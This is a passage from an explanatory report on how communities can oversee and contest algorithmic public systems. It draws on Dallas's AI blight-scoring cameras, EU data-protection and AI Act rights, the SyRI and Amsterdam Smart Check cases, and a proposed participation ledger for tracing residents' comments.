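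Accurate software would not resolve every objection, though. Chad West, a council member, warned that the programme could become "a tax on the poor", which could happen even if every detection were correct. Residents of the Bottom, a historic neighbourhood that began as a settlement of freed slaves, fear that stricter enforcement threatens the neighbourhood, though officials deny that this is the aim. Staff who review one photograph at a time cannot address an objection to the whole programme.

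The Dallas city council can stop the scoring, but the residents it affects can only ask councillors to do so. The city can end the contract with ten days' notice and no penalty, and councillors decide each year whether to fund it. West proposed cutting the money, then withdrew the proposal after the city manager agreed to a hearing in December 2026.

### What European law gives individuals

European rules on automated decisions are among the strongest anywhere. They do not apply in Dallas, but they show how much a person could demand from a similar system elsewhere.

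Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. They are lawful only in certain cases, such as when the person has agreed. The person can then usually contest the decision, give their own view and demand that a human step in.

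Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it generally no longer applies if an official with real influence reviews the output. Adding a human reviewer can therefore take away a person's right to demand human review. Regulators do not count a reviewer who approves everything as meaningful human involvement. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in protection further in 2023, when it ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

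If Dallas were in Europe, a homeowner there could try the same argument, since staff would write only to people whose homes the software had flagged. But the letter formally requires nothing, so its effect may not be significant enough. The woman in Lagos would have an even weaker case, because a deprivation rating for a 100-metre square may not count as personal data.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits. The list has no entry for maps of deprived neighbourhoods or scores for untidy houses. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on this list.

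| Rule | What it provides | Who can use it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Human intervention and a chance to contest the decision | The person concerned | In force since 2018 |
| AI Act, human oversight | Trained overseers who can override or stop the system | Nobody directly; it is a duty on suppliers and users | Applies from December 2027 |
| AI Act, impact assessment | A written account of who might be harmed and how they can complain | Mainly the regulator, which public bodies must notify | Applies from December 2027 |
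| AI Act, right to explanation | The system's role in a decision and the main reasons for it | The person concerned | Uncertain |

The last row is uncertain. The right to an explanation is in a different part of the Act from the postponed rules, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules defining those systems are among those postponed. Someone who asked for an explanation now would probably have to argue about whether the right applies yet.

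### Can a community use these rights together?

These laws give groups some help. Under the GDPR, people can appoint a non-profit organisation to complain for them, and a public body planning to process their data should seek their views "where appropriate". Under the AI Act, any person or organisation can report a suspected breach to the regulator. But the complaint or report has to be that somebody broke the law, and it is usually legal for a map to use an idea of deprivation that a neighbourhood thinks is wrong.

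A Dutch case shows how an organised group can still win. The government's SyRI system combined official records to pick out people who might be committing fraud, and authorities used it in poorer neighbourhoods. Civil-rights groups and a trade-union federation sued. In 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked. The groups had to prove this breach of a human right, because residents' objections to being singled out would not have been enough to win.

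Voting is another way for a community to act together. The City of Austin's *Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) Act* (2026), a resolution on the city council's agenda in February 2026, called for an ordinance on when surveillance technology needs the council's approval. A rule like this would move the debate to before the purchase, when it is easier to say no. Councillors from across the city would still make the decision, and they might outvote those from the few districts where a system is used most.

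### The Amsterdam council that asked the city to stop

Amsterdam did consult an organised group of affected people before it used a system. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025) describes Smart Check, a model meant to pick out welfare applications that deserved an investigation for fraud or mistakes. The city built it to use 15 characteristics of each applicant, such as their assets, and to leave out nationality and gender.

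In autumn 2021, officials began presenting the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of 15 people that included benefit recipients and their advocates. Its members objected, and the city responded by reducing the number of characteristics, including dropping some that could cause bias, such as age. The members still opposed the plan, and in March 2022 they wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should stop it. They called it disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

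At 3 per cent, 48 of 1,600 applications would be fraudulent. Suppose a model catches 80 per cent of those and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the honest applications. It would flag about 38 fraudulent applications and 155 honest ones, so four out of five people under investigation would have done nothing wrong. This example overstates the share of people wrongly flagged in the real case, because Smart Check was also meant to find honest mistakes, which are more common than fraud.

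The city went ahead with the model. The first version wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch applicants, so the developers changed how much weight the model gave to different cases in its training data. In tests, this largely removed the difference. In 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often, and it was no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. The city ended the project that November.

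The Participation Council could influence how Smart Check worked, but not whether the city built it. Officials acted on the council's comments about which characteristics to use, because those improved a system they had already decided to build, but not on its objection to scoring applicants in the first place. The pilot ended about 20 months after the council's letter, when Smart Check failed the city's own tests.

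If the refusal had been binding, the model would never have scored those 1,600 people, but the city would not have learned that a correction for bias can seem to work in tests and then fail in real use. The failed pilot also doesn't settle the council's main objection, because a better model might have passed both tests and the council's members could still have considered it disproportionate.

### Registers and inventories

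In 2020, Amsterdam and Helsinki opened public registers of the algorithms they use. Each entry states what a system is for, what data it uses, how people oversee it and whom to contact. Dallas homeowners could have learned about blight scores from a register before any letters arrived. But an entry describes the system as a whole, so the owner of the chimney could not have learned from it why the score was 2.

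Organisers can use Mushkani's *Voices in the Loop*, the inventory of 131 participatory AI projects described earlier, to see how others have involved people and at what stage. It catalogues whole projects, so a participant can't use it to find out what happened to a comment she made at a workshop.

### How a ledger would follow one comment

The participation ledger, which Mushkani proposed in 2026, is designed to record exactly that. It is a database in which each comment, each change to the system and each test is a separate entry with its own identifier, and the links between entries show what led to what. Mushkani illustrates it with an invented consultation about a waterfront promenade, in which an AI system draws possible designs:

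1. Participants notice that the pictures leave out continuous paths for wheelchairs. A facilitator records their prompt and their reason for objecting, along with the terms on which others may reuse it and what the participants are paid.
2. The developers change the instructions behind the pictures so that they must show ramps and continuous paths. They record this change and link it to the comment.
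3. They attach a test, which consists of a fixed set of prompts and a scoring guide that participants wrote.
4. The current version of the system passes, and the ledger stores the result.
5. A later version fails the same test. A community steward issues a voucher that pauses the picture generator until the developers repair it and it passes again.
6. The people who contributed the test receive a credit, which the organisation can convert into payment.

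The stored test is the most useful part. Suppose the woman in Lagos reports that vans reach her door, and the developers add the missing street to their data. A year later they switch to a newer road map that lacks that street. Under the current system, nobody would notice unless she checked her square again. With a ledger, her square would be in a set of places where residents had confirmed car access, and the new version would fail the test before the city used it.

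If she had wrongly reported a square as accessible, the test would mark down every later version that rated it correctly. Someone independent would need to check such reports before they became a permanent part of the test, perhaps by visiting the street.

A link in the ledger is also only the developers' account of why they changed something. Mushkani acknowledges that developers might leave out awkward comments or link only convenient ones. The design chains entries with digital fingerprints, so rewriting or deleting an old entry leaves a detectable trace, but this doesn't protect comments that were never entered. Stewards could reduce this risk by co-signing changes or by blocking a new version until it has the required links and test results.

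A steward's voucher can stop a system only within an organisation that has agreed to obey such vouchers, through its contracts or through software that blocks a release. The ledger could also expose people, because an official who wanted to punish complainers might use a record that connects a tenant to a complaint about the city. Mushkani therefore allows pseudonyms and restricted access, but these make it harder for outsiders to check the record.

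### What has anyone tested?

Very little of this has been tried. Mushkani wrote a formal template for ledger entries and confirmed that a computer could check sample entries against it. This shows that the information fits the format, but not that busy officials would fill it in, that residents would understand it, or that a voucher would ever stop anything.

Mushkani also looked for the required information in the public documents of four urban projects that had involved people in AI. The documents for three projects explained how organisers recruited participants, but only one set out the terms of payment. None fully explained which contributions led to which changes. Three described the links in general terms, and the fourth didn't describe them. Mushkani had worked on three of the projects, so unfamiliarity with the material probably doesn't explain the gaps. The findings may still understate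 what happened, because Mushkani counted anything ambiguous as missing.

A real trial could start by measuring, as Mushkani suggests, whether an independent reviewer can trace a comment to a change and verify the test within a set time. Giving residents the same task would reveal more. For example, a hundred people who had corrected a map could each get 15 minutes to find out whether the developers had accepted their correction and why. If the reviewers succeeded and the residents didn't, the ledger would have made the project transparent only to professionals.

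### Who has seen the errors, the reasons and the changes?

That imbalance already exists in the projects described so far, where review has often made errors visible, but mainly to the people who run the system. A research paper gives the error rates of the road-access maps, but the coloured map doesn't show residents of Kano that high ratings there are usually wrong. In Dallas, staff can see which detections they reject, but the city has published no rejection rate.

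The reasons behind judgements have been harder for everyone to find. The mapmakers got votes without explanations, and residents would need technical skill to trace how their own map square got its rating. Readers of the school district's AI-written stories could at least open the comments behind each story, though the citations were often wrong.

The effect of a correction is the hardest part of the process to see. Wikipedia editors could watch a shared label change as they discussed it, but most of the mapping projects combine corrections from many people and release a new version later. A resident can compare the old and new colours on the map but can't tell whether her vote, better satellite data or a different cut-off caused the change.

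I know of no study that measures residents' understanding of a system before and after they review it. So the evidence supports a fairly narrow conclusion, that review produces information about errors, which reaches the people affected only if somebody decides to share it. Sharing it takes little extra work once the information exists. Dallas could print the photograph, the score and the reviewer's reason on each notice, together with the steps for disputing them. People tend to find a process fairer when they can contest it, and they need to know about a judgement to contest it.

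### What would give certification force?

A community's approval is binding only if the city agrees, before the community decides, not to use the system for a specific purpose without that approval. If the city may go ahead when the community refuses or doesn't answer, the community is only giving advice, as it was in Amsterdam.

The agreement also has to bind the supplier, since City Detect configures the software in Dallas. The easiest way to do this is through the contract. It already lets Dallas leave with ten days' notice, so the city could commit to leaving, or to switching off the scores in a district, when residents withdraw their approval.

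Approval should cover one version of a system and one use. Residents might accept cameras that report dumped rubbish on public land but reject using the same cameras to check for violations at people's homes. If the company retrained the software or added chimney paint to the list of violations, the approval would lapse until residents had reviewed the change. Small updates could go through on stored tests alone, because reviewing every one would soon take up all the reviewers' time.

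The people who certify need evidence and time to study it. In Dallas, the evidence would be the share of detections that staff reject, error rates by area from a random sample of inspections, and the number of notices and citations in each district. The certifiers also need pay and an adviser who doesn't work for the city. Otherwise they could end up like the elected residents in Providence, who endorsed a plan that most of them hadn't understood.

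Deciding who may certify a map is harder. The woman in Lagos can correct her own square, but she can't approve a map for her neighbours. Approval requires representatives whom residents choose and can replace, and who speak for an area with a known boundary. The table below applies these conditions to Dallas. Its right-hand column is one possible design, which no city has tested.

| Condition | Dallas in September 2026 | A version with force |
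|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The city council, for the whole city | Elected residents of each district, for their district |
| What they decide on | A contract for cameras and software | One use of one version, such as notices about private homes |
| Evidence beforehand | Slides about the system's purpose and features | Error rates from independent inspections |
| If they refuse | No procedure | The city removes the district's homes from the queue |
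| After an update | No new approval described | Approval lapses unless the new version passes the stored tests |

A district's refusal would need limits. The city has to act if a wall is about to fall on a pavement, whatever the neighbours think of blight scores, and inspectors could still respond to complaints as they did before the cameras. Approval also needs limits, because a majority of homeowners might certify a system that mostly penalises a few elderly neighbours who can't mow their lawns. Those neighbours should keep their right to see the evidence and challenge a notice, even if everyone else on the street has voted for the cameras.

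According to *Dallas City Council Approves the Use of Innovative AI Technology* (City of Dallas, 2025), Dallas approved its contract in December and planned to have the cameras running by spring. Inspections and votes in every district would probably also have added months, and might have left some districts with cameras and others without. I think that delay is reasonable for a system that can lead to fines. For a map that only helps researchers choose where to hold their next workshop, a comment box and a prompt reply would probably be enough.
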